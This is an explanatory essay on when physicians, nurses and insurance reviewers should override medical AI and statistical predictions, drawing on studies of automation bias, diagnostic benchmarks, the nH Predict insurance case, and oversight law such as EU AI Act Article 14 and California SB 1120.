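In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of forecasting outcomes such as whether a patient will recover. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts of the case using training and intuition, while in statistical prediction a formula or table combines them in a fixed way. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that had tried both, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert. Woods reports in *Robophobia*, a law review article about bias against machines, that large meta-analyses in many fields have since supported Meehl, and that doctors still favour their own intuitions seventy years later.

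Meehl accepted overriding a formula when an observer has private information that strongly affects the prediction. Suppose a formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90 percent probability that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because its inputs don't include the fracture, which makes it very unlikely that he will go.

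Few facts are as decisive as a broken leg. If the formula gives a 90 percent probability that the professor will go to the cinema, the odds are 9 to 1, so a new fact reverses the prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on nights when he stays at home as on nights when he goes out. If the observer notices only that he looks tired, and he looks tired twice as often on the nights he stays in, the probability falls to 82 percent and the prediction stands. Meehl worried that experts treat far too many facts as broken legs. The higher the predicted probability, the stronger the contrary fact has to be. A fact four times as common on nights at home is enough to reduce an 80 percent probability to even odds, but a 96 percent probability requires a fact 24 times as common.

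Some clinical facts are strong enough to justify overriding a model. *Clinical cognition in the age of cardiovascular AI* gives the example of a model that assigns a low risk to a patient with ongoing chest pain, a changing electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) or low blood pressure. In this case, the clinician should resist the model and escalate care. Some of these signs may have appeared after the model received its data.

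Software can also find the decisive fact. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an AI model that scanned an emergency patient's records and correctly suggested that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, might explain the symptoms. The case comes from a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, in which the model matched and often outperformed doctors. Unlike Meehl's observer, who had a fact that the formula lacked, a busy physician may miss facts in a long patient record that the AI picks up.

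Physicians may fail to use critical information even when they have it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, reports two experiments on whether professional physicians with access to such information override an AI's errors. The physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI's suggestions.

### A heart-sound classifier that failed in stages

A physician may also need to override an AI because it has stopped working properly. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether 48 physicians and senior medical students would notice a malfunction. The participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. According to the instructions, the AI had classified 96 percent of heart sounds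 correctly in validation, including 97 percent of the abnormal ones and 89 percent of the normal ones.

In fact, the researchers had edited the AI's recommendations by hand. Nine of ten were correct in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired sounds with on-screen pictures from different recordings, as an extra sign that the system had broken down. Half the sounds in each block were normal, and the researchers had used a pilot study to make the blocks similarly difficult.

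Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Psychologists call the second procedure cognitive forcing. The researchers expected it to help because people who have already examined the evidence should be less likely to adopt a wrong answer from the AI.

In the first block, the participants were right 81 percent of the time on average. They would have scored 90 percent by copying the AI, so their overrides lowered their average score by about nine percentage points. These averages imply that they rejected about 10 percent of the correct recommendations if they all accepted the one wrong recommendation, and about 21 percent if they all caught it. Both figures are well above the 5 percent assumed in the earlier worked example for the formula V.

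The participants' accuracy had fallen to 58 percent by the last block. Every recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so they overrode 58 percent of the recommendations and followed the other 42 percent, which were missed overrides.

In the three later blocks, the participants did better than the AI but worse than the cognitive forcing group had done before seeing the AI's advice. That group's unaided accuracy did not decline significantly during the experiment, so the sounds had not become harder. The bad advice was leading people away from correct answers they could have reached by themselves.

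Only 6 of the 48 reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. The decline may have been hard to detect partly for statistical reasons. If their errors are unrelated, a physician who is right about three sounds in four would disagree with a 90 percent accurate AI on about three sounds in ten, and with a 50 percent accurate AI on about five in ten. A rise from three disagreements to five could easily be chance, and the physician may be the one who is wrong in any of them. With an AI that is always wrong, the number would rise to seven or eight, which is harder to attribute to chance or to the physician's own errors.

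In the cognitive forcing group, participants' confidence in their own first answers had dropped by the third block, but their trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led people to question their own judgment when they should have questioned the AI.

Cognitive forcing, which required participants to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, did not improve accuracy overall. In the last of the four blocks, participants who answered first were right 52 percent of the time, against 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. The pattern across the blocks differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.037), but the gap in the last block is only about 1.7 times its standard error, by a rough calculation from the published figures. These results give good reason to doubt that forming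 a view first offers much protection, but only weak evidence that it reduces accuracy.

The researchers propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the physician and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the physician alone. Participants missed the first standard when the AI was reliable and the second when it was not. A hospital has to choose a standard before it can judge whether its physicians' overrides are working, because the first is much harder to meet when the AI is better than the staff.

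The experiment has several limits. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. The two groups' results did not differ, but 11 doctors are too few to rule out an effect of experience. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the scores, and the mismatch between sound and picture makes the last block hard to interpret. Real malfunctions are usually subtler than a fall to zero. The participants also had no patient to examine and almost no medical history, so they lacked most of the private information that might justify an override. Doctors in clinics have more of that information but also face fatigue and time pressure.

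The results support an earlier warning in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) that watchful clinicians are an unreliable safeguard. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share the job of looking for malfunctions. Hospitals and developers can use monitoring tools to detect a change across many patients, while a single doctor sees only a handful of odd results.

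### When the AI is far more accurate than the physician

Schlicker and colleagues deliberately made the AI in their study unreliable. Physicians face a different problem if the AI is much better at diagnosis than they are. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents work like a panel of doctors, asking questions, ordering tests and debating possible diagnoses.

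*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint on the same system, explains how the test works. A physician or an AI starts with a short summary of a case and has to ask for everything else. A separate language model acts as gatekeeper and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. The test therefore measures whether the physician or AI knows what to look for and can interpret it. It also records the cost of the diagnostic tests they order.

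EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On a set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

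The comparison on complex cases is somewhat unfair to the physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* notes that the journal selects cases for difficulty and teaching value, so physicians would be expected to find them hard. In a hospital, a specialist or a team would normally take over such a patient, and the study included neither. This objection applies less to the emergency cases, where the gap was still 33 points. But all the cases were simulated, and a correct diagnosis does not guarantee good treatment. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

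If the physician's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the physician would be right and the AI wrong in 9.4 percent of the emergency cases (47 percent of the 20 percent that the AI misses). The AI would be right and the physician wrong in 42.4 percent. A physician who insisted on their own diagnosis would therefore reject a correct AI diagnosis in favor of a wrong one 4.5 times as often as they corrected an AI error.

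| Cases | AI accuracy | Physician accuracy | Only the physician is right | Only the AI is right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill, for comparison | 80% | 80% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 1.0 |
| Emergency department | 80% | 47% | 9.4% | 42.4% | 4.5 |
| Complex journal cases | 83% | 36% | 6.1% | 53.1% | 8.7 |

Suppose a physician overrides the AI in 60 percent of the emergency cases where only the physician is right, and in 20 percent of those where only the AI is right. In 1,000 cases, the overrides would correct about 56 diagnoses and introduce about 85 errors, for a net loss of 29. To break even, the physician would have to override the AI in only about 13 percent of the cases where it alone is right, or about 7 percent when the cases are complex. A colleague as skilled as the AI, with the same habits as the physician, would correct 96 diagnoses and introduce 32 errors, for a net gain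 of 64.

The physician's knowledge is still useful. Someone who could always tell whether the physician or the AI was right would raise accuracy on the emergency cases from 80 to 89 percent. But it is hard to know when the physician should overrule the AI. A feeling of disagreement is a poor guide because the AI is more accurate, so when they disagree and only one is right, it is usually the AI.

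The calculation depends on several simplifications. Hard cases tend to be hard for everyone, and if the AI and the physician fail on the same patients, the physician has fewer chances to help than the table shows. Two other simplifications may understate how much the physician can help. The physicians in the study diagnosed from scratch, and recognising a mistake in someone else's diagnosis may be easier than producing the right one. They could also obtain only the facts in the case file, whereas a physician with a real patient may see or hear something that the AI lacks, as Meehl's observer did.

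A physician who doubts the AI's diagnosis can also order another test instead of substituting a different diagnosis. If the AI was right, the result is an added expense and a delay rather than a misdiagnosis. Physicians therefore need much less reason to suspend a recommendation than to reject it.

The gap may well grow. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, much of the system's improvement came from the underlying AI models, and Microsoft's way of coordinating them added a further gain. The best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

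### Breast screening

Radiologists have more experience with diagnostic AI than any other physicians. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* reports that about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices the FDA had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology. Breast screening is a useful example because radiologists make the same decision thousands of times and later examinations can reveal many of the errors.

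Computers were marking suspicious areas on mammograms long before deep learning, and researchers soon noticed automation bias. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues, in which experienced physicians failed to overrule 33 to 48 percent of a system's incorrect advice on mammograms. It also cites a 2003 study by Tsai and colleagues, in which physicians read electrocardiograms more accurately with correct advice than with none, but far less accurately with incorrect advice. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, people followed 42 percent of wrong recommendations, which is within Alberdi's range, although the tasks and the technology were different.

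The German PRAIM study, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, followed the use of AI in routine mammogram screening of 463,094 women at 12 sites. The 119 radiologists who read the mammograms used AI support for 260,739 of the women. In the German programme, two radiologists examine each mammogram. If either finds it suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

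The AI labelled mammograms as normal when it rated them very unlikely to show cancer, and the radiologist could see that label from the start. It also had a "safety net" for mammograms that it rated highly suspicious. If the radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, a warning appeared with the location of the suspicious area and a prompt to look again. The radiologist could accept or reject the warning.

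The safety net produced warnings for 3,959 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 (27 percent) and rejected 2,882. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnoses of breast cancer. A radiologist had initially judged each of these mammograms unsuspicious, although a second radiologist might have caught some of the cancers without the AI.

The radiologists could have rejected 73 percent of the warnings without being stubborn, because cancer is rare in screening and even a good system produces many false alarms when it searches for something rare. About one in five of the warnings they accepted turned out to be cancer, and the rejected ones presumably looked less convincing. If 2 percent of the rejected warnings concerned real cancers, the radiologists made 58 false overrides and more than 2,800 correct ones. The actual percentage matters a great deal, but it cannot be calculated from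 the counts of accepted warnings, and a cancer behind a rejected warning might be found only months or years later.

Screening with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was slightly lower. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, so the study was not a randomised trial, and the researchers had to adjust statistically for differences between the groups. The result still shows that physicians can reject most of an AI's warnings and detect more cancers with its help than without it.

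One possible reason is the timing of the warning. The radiologist had already formed a view when it appeared, as had the participants in the cognitive forcing group. But the warning prompted a second look at one place on the image, where the radiologist could find visible evidence for or against it, whereas the heart-sound AI only gave a different answer. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies also differed in the participants' experience and the AI's reliability.

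### Physicians and AI as a team

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known pooled analysis of human-AI teams. It combined 106 experiments, from medicine and many other fields, that each tested humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than humans alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small effect.

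Human-AI teams tended to outperform both the human and the AI working alone when the human was better at the task, but adding a human tended to lower the AI's performance when the AI was better. One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI has failed at it. Teams also tended to lose accuracy on decisions, such as choosing between diagnoses, and to do better at creating content.

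The experiments in this analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, before the current generation of AI systems. If AI is now better than physicians at more diagnostic tasks, then more of medicine falls in the group of tasks where human involvement tended to reduce accuracy. The first block of the heart-sound experiment, in which the AI was 90 percent accurate, fits that pattern.

A more recent review, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, describes how the loss can occur. Physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions, and accept inaccurate ones that agree with what they already believed. Missed and false overrides can therefore have the same cause. A physician who suspects pneumonia may accept an AI's incorrect diagnosis of pneumonia in one patient and reject its correct diagnosis of heart failure in another. Telling such a physician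 to trust the AI more, or less, would reduce one error and increase the other.

Results are better where AI gives the physician something extra to consider. Knowable Magazine cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials in which AI-assisted colonoscopies found more polyps (growths in the bowel that can become cancerous) than conventional ones. During a colonoscopy, the doctor can inspect a spot that the software has marked and move on if nothing is there, so a false alarm wastes little time and takes no special insight to reject. However, finding more polyps does not necessarily prevent more deaths, because some polyps would never have caused harm.

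The combined score also doesn't measure how physicians' skills change over time. Schlicker and colleagues note that long reliance on accurate AI may erode diagnostic skills, and that requiring doctors to form their own view could help preserve them. Cognitive forcing might then be worth the extra time even if it doesn't help the current patient, because a physician's override is useful only if the physician can still diagnose without the AI.

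### Who should have the final word?

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but they argue that clinicians should remain accountable for treatment. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Like Paté-Cornell, they hold that there is no single correct answer about which risks a patient should accept. Clinical trials and guidelines also reflect the populations studied, while patients often have several illnesses, difficult social circumstances or goals that the trials did not measure.

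Parsons and Rodman conclude that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine", and that someone has to be accountable for doing so. For example, a patient may be unable to travel to the clinic for the weekly blood tests that a drug requires. A less effective drug that needs no tests may then be better, even if the AI has correctly identified the disease and its standard treatment. A doctor who overrides the recommendation for that reason does not have to be better than the AI at diagnosis.

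Their second argument, about motivation, is that a clinician who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again will weigh the options differently from a system with no stake in it. That is probably true, but the clinician may not weigh them better. A doctor who fears blame for a missed cancer has a personal reason to order more tests than the patient would want. The patient's right to refuse tests gives some protection.

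Parsons and Rodman also say that clinicians really own a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome. A doctor who signs off on dozens of AI reports without thinking about them would not meet this condition and would be accountable in name only. The heart-sound experiment is discouraging here too, because participants who reasoned first and saw the AI's answer afterwards still followed much of its bad advice.

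Woods is more concerned about the harm that people do by rejecting good machines. Woods asks whether an algorithm outperforms the current way of doing a task, and does not consider flaws alone a reason to reject it. *Robophobia* describes studies in which patients were less willing to book an appointment for a diagnosis by a machine, would pay significantly more for a human, and preferred the human even after hearing that the human was less effective. Some of the harm may fall on people whom doctors already serve badly. Woods cites research in which algorithms spotted diseases on the X-rays of underserved patients that doctors had missed because of implicit bias.

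A literature survey that Woods quotes found that doctors generally prefer their intuition to statistical models, and that others rate them as less professional and competent if they rely on computerised aids. A doctor may therefore override good advice partly to appear competent. Woods also recounts a 2014 advertising campaign by an American nurses' union, in which a robot nurse called FRANK misdiagnoses a man, causes the amputation of his leg and tells him he is pregnant.

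Much of this evidence concerns what people say they would prefer, which can differ from what they do when given a recommendation. Participants in the heart-sound experiment trusted a failing machine too much, and Woods accepts that people sometimes rely too heavily on algorithms, even ones they distrusted at first. A patient who chooses a less accurate human doctor may not be making a mistake. Woods calls the preference odd "if one cares most about health outcomes", but some patients may care more about having a person who listens to them.

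Woods has the stronger case on diagnosis. If an AI is right 80 percent of the time and a physician 47 percent, routinely preferring the physician's answer would leave many patients with the wrong diagnosis. Parsons and Rodman have the stronger case where the recommendation depends on the patient's circumstances and goals. Michigan Public reports that the AI in the Harvard study also did well at decisions about managing patients' care, so the boundary between the two is not fixed. Still, such a test can show whether a plan is medically sound, but not whether a particular patient would want it.

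The legal scholar Nicholson Price would go further than either side in removing clinicians from routine checking. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that he favours systems that depend less on overextended clinicians and could extend medical expertise to more people. Regulators would test how well an AI performs with minimal supervision, and experts would later audit random samples of its work. Such an audit could have revealed the heart-sound AI's decline much sooner than the participants did, because an auditor who knew the correct diagnoses would have found four errors in the second block of ten. A later audit would do little for a patient with the medical equivalent of a broken leg, whose doctor has to notice the exception before treatment begins.

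## Hospital staff and insurance reviewers: the right to override in law and at work

A physician who disagrees with an AI can usually override it. Nurses and insurance case managers have supervisors, caseloads and performance targets, and they often need someone's permission to depart from the software's recommendations. An employer's written policy may give them the right to override the software, but the employer can still make that right hard to use.

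### A sepsis alert at UC Davis

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, can kill within days, so many hospitals run software that scans patient records for early signs of it. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises the account of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento who received a sepsis alert, which The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. She said that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol, that she needed a physician's approval to override the alert, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test was negative.

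UC Davis told the Journal that it recommends such protocols but does not require them. It said a nurse who strongly disagrees with an alert should use clinical judgment and contact the physician, and would face discipline only for something "blatantly against standards of care". The nurse's and the hospital's accounts overlap, since both have the nurse calling a physician. A nurse who believes the rule is strict will also act as if it were. As of late 2026, no court or regulator has backed either account.

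The negative test does not show that Beebe was right to object. If missing a case of sepsis is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary blood test, the test is worth doing whenever the probability of sepsis exceeds 1 percent, as in the pneumonia example. So a nurse who was 95 percent sure that the patient did not have sepsis should still draw the blood. Beebe's private information also gave reasons both to doubt the alert and to take it seriously. Leukaemia alters the white blood cell count, which many sepsis screening rules treat as a sign of infection, but it also makes patients more vulnerable to infection. Her complaint that the alert came without reasons ("I can't know why") is stronger, because she had no way to check what information it was based on.

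In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24 percent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of that group, 17 percent (about 43 nurses) said they could override the algorithm on their own, 31 percent said they could not override it, and 34 percent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The union criticizes the use of AI in hospitals, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

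The threat of discipline can also keep staff from overriding AI when they should. If a hospital punishes nurses for mistaken overrides but not for following mistaken alerts, following an alert is safer for the nurse even when it is worse for the patient. Clinicians warned the Journal that nurses who face such penalties will rely on AI more heavily. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a Michigan hospital, has noticed that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

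### nH Predict and the 1 percent target

naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the US public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of these plans, bought the company in 2020. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients and forecasts how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home for rehabilitation.

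Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents showing that case managers had a target of keeping their patients' total length of stay less than 1 percent above the algorithm's forecast. The target for 2022 had been 3 percent.

One case manager had 27 patients. If the algorithm allotted each of them 17 days, the total would be 459 days and the allowance 4.6 days, so one patient who needed five extra days would exceed the allowance unless others left early. Even if the forecasts were right on average and every discharge decision were medically perfect, individual stays would still vary. If they varied around the forecast with a standard deviation of six days, the total would have a standard deviation of about 31 days. The case manager would then miss the target about 44 percent of the time by chance alone, and the surest way to meet it would be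 to stop asking for extensions.

naviHealth replied that the target used company-wide data, was one of several measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. Chance variation mostly cancels out over many thousands of patients, so the target makes more sense for a whole company than for one employee. But one of the documents listed it among a case manager's own performance goals.

On paper, the staff had considerable power to depart from the forecast. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that care coordinators, the frontline staff, can approve care but cannot deny it, and that only a physician, called a medical director, can issue a denial, after reviewing the patient's clinical information. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

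But the former employees who spoke to Ross and Herman said that most of their requests for longer stays failed and that they could lose their jobs for missing the length-of-stay target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including that target, and for late paperwork. In 2021, employees complained that physicians were cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor answered that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Until November 2023, frontline staff also had to send certain requests to a physician even if they would have approved them, such as those from most permanent nursing-home residents.

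UnitedHealth said it neither used the tool to deny care nor rewarded staff for doing so. It said that medical directors make denials under Medicare's criteria and that physicians were sent the more complex cases. Several former employees thought the algorithm was useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need. One approved of its aim of getting people home sooner, where they usually want to be and are less likely to catch an infection. The former employees objected to managers treating its forecasts as deadlines.

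Patients can override a denial by appealing, but this takes time they may not have. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm forecast a 15-day stay, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a couple of days after the forecast end date. She stayed for nearly three months, which cost almost $40,000, before a federal judge ruled that the insurer should pay in full. A former case manager said that when patients won a faster type of appeal, naviHealth nearly always denied them again at the next review.

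### What the courts have decided

Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, and let two contract claims continue. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise it made in its insurance documents that its clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The ruling does not establish any of the plaintiffs' factual allegations, because a court must assume they are true at this stage.

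The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, on the pay and discipline of the staff who make care recommendations, and on its internal AI review board. The order did not resolve whether the tool decided coverage. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027.

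| Claim | Where it comes from | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Case managers had a 1 percent target | Internal documents reported by Ross and Herman | naviHealth accepts that the target existed but disputes how it used it |
| Missing the target could cost staff their jobs | Former employees | UnitedHealth says it considers many factors |
| nH Predict replaced physicians' decisions | The lawsuit | UnitedHealth denies it; no court has ruled |
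| Over 90 percent of denials fail on appeal | The lawsuit | Allegation only |
| UnitedHealthcare should have paid for Millam's care | A judge's ruling | Finding, for one patient |

Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the 90 percent figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, though many people have repeated it as the algorithm's error rate. Potter adds that the complaint puts the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2 percent. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals and about 1.8 reversals. Those figures provide almost no information about the other 998 denials, and patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal.

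### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is meant to secure a usable override for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It places the main duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

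Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable human overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Under point (a), they must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. For a sepsis alert, that could include knowing how well it works in patients with leukaemia. Under point (b), they must be able to remain aware of automation bias. A provider might try to meet this with a warning in training, although the heart-sound experiment suggests that people can follow bad advice without noticing that a system has deteriorated. Under point (c), they must be able to interpret the output correctly. A case manager would need to know, for instance, whether "17 days" is an average for similar patients or a limit.

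Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. In a hospital, that state might be a return to manual checks, since switching off an alert without replacing it could be dangerous. Paragraph 5 covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

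Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital that gave nurses an override button but no authority to use it would have trouble meeting the oversight requirement. But neither article expressly forbids an employer from penalizing staff for overriding the system, so employees would have to argue that a penalty deprives them of the required authority or support.

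None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage and public authorities' decisions on eligibility for healthcare. The later date applies to AI in products that already need outside safety approval, including many medical devices, and would probably cover a sepsis alert sold in Europe. A tool like nH Predict is harder to classify, because the Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but does not clearly cover a private insurer's decision to stop paying for care.

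### California's SB 1120

California has a narrower law, SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025. It covers health insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, or rely solely on data about groups of patients. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

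Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system's output, whereas SB 1120 reserves the decision to a clinician. SB 1120 therefore protects patients better against an inattentive overseer, provided the clinician actually considers the case. But it sets no minimum time for a review and does not ban targets like naviHealth's. An insurer could formally comply by having physicians sign whatever the software suggested, and a patient would struggle to prove it.

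The law also probably does not apply to the Minnesota case, because federal standards for Medicare Advantage override most state law. Federal regulators have a similar rule for those plans. They told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay but may not end care based on that prediction alone, and that a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

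### Does human oversight protect people or excuse the system?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that requiring people to oversee algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they miss the algorithm's errors and override it when they should not. The policies also legitimise flawed systems, since an agency can justify adopting a controversial algorithm by pointing to the person who will check it. If the algorithm then causes harm, the blame moves from the officials who chose it and the company that built it to a frontline worker who could not have corrected it.

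UnitedHealth's defence is that physicians make the denials. This is a good defence only if the physicians exercised real judgment. Otherwise, their signatures made a computer's forecast look like a medical decision, which is what Green fears. Some of the blame has gone to people with little power. Lynch recalled patients' relatives screaming at her when payment was about to end, although she could not issue a denial and said her requests for longer stays usually failed.

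Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, accepts much of this diagnosis but blames the way organisations build oversight, which leaves people watching passively, with no explanation of the output and no practice at handling failures. Htin wants them to do part of the task themselves, see when the system is outside the conditions it was trained for, and practise dealing with its errors. One of the proposals is that judges enter their own reasoning before they see a risk score. The heart-sound experiment gives little support for that technique, since answering first did not improve accuracy.

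Concern, a system developed at Columbia University, is a more encouraging example. It estimates the risk that a patient is deteriorating from how often nurses check on the patient and what they write, including notes such as "seems off". When Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston adopted it, an alert prompted nurses to work out what was wrong. The warnings came 5 to 26 hours earlier than with traditional methods, according to initial results reported by Becker's Hospital Review. These results show that software can make use of what staff notice, but they do not measure how well nurses override Concern.

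Green and Htin disagree mainly about what should happen before anyone knows whether the oversight works. Green would require an agency to give evidence that an algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it as planned, and would let the public review that case before the algorithm is adopted. Htin would allow the system into use and hold the organisation liable if it had skipped the design work. Green's approach is safer when a mistake deprives a frail patient of weeks of care that a later payment cannot restore. It is less attractive when the AI is already much better than current practice, because patients go without the better care during the delay.

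### Liability for following or rejecting advice

A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. If a clinician had advice from an AI, a court would probably ask what a reasonable colleague would have done with the same advice and facts. Whether the clinician followed or rejected the advice would not by itself decide whether they were negligent.

Htin analyses this with the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand. Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a nurse rejects a sepsis alert and skips the blood test. The test has a burden of 5, missed sepsis means a loss of 1,000, and the probability of sepsis is 2 percent. P × L is then 20, which is more than 5, so skipping the test looks negligent,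 even though 98 in 100 such patients would not have sepsis. If an earlier test has already reduced the probability to 0.2 percent, P × L is 2, which is less than 5, so rejecting the alert is reasonable.

The same reasoning can count against someone who follows advice. A medical director who ends a nursing-home stay on the forecast date without opening the patient's chart skips a precaution that takes perhaps twenty minutes. The chart might show that the patient still needs intravenous antibiotics. If the employer assigns too many cases for the director to read the charts, the employer may be the negligent party, since it could have hired more reviewers.

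Jurors may treat accepting and rejecting an AI's advice differently. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and whose patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice brought no similar benefit. A clinician who wants to avoid a lawsuit therefore has some reason to follow advice to provide standard care, even when a patient's circumstances call for something else.

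Htin describes a similar trap for social workers who use predictive software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while the company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

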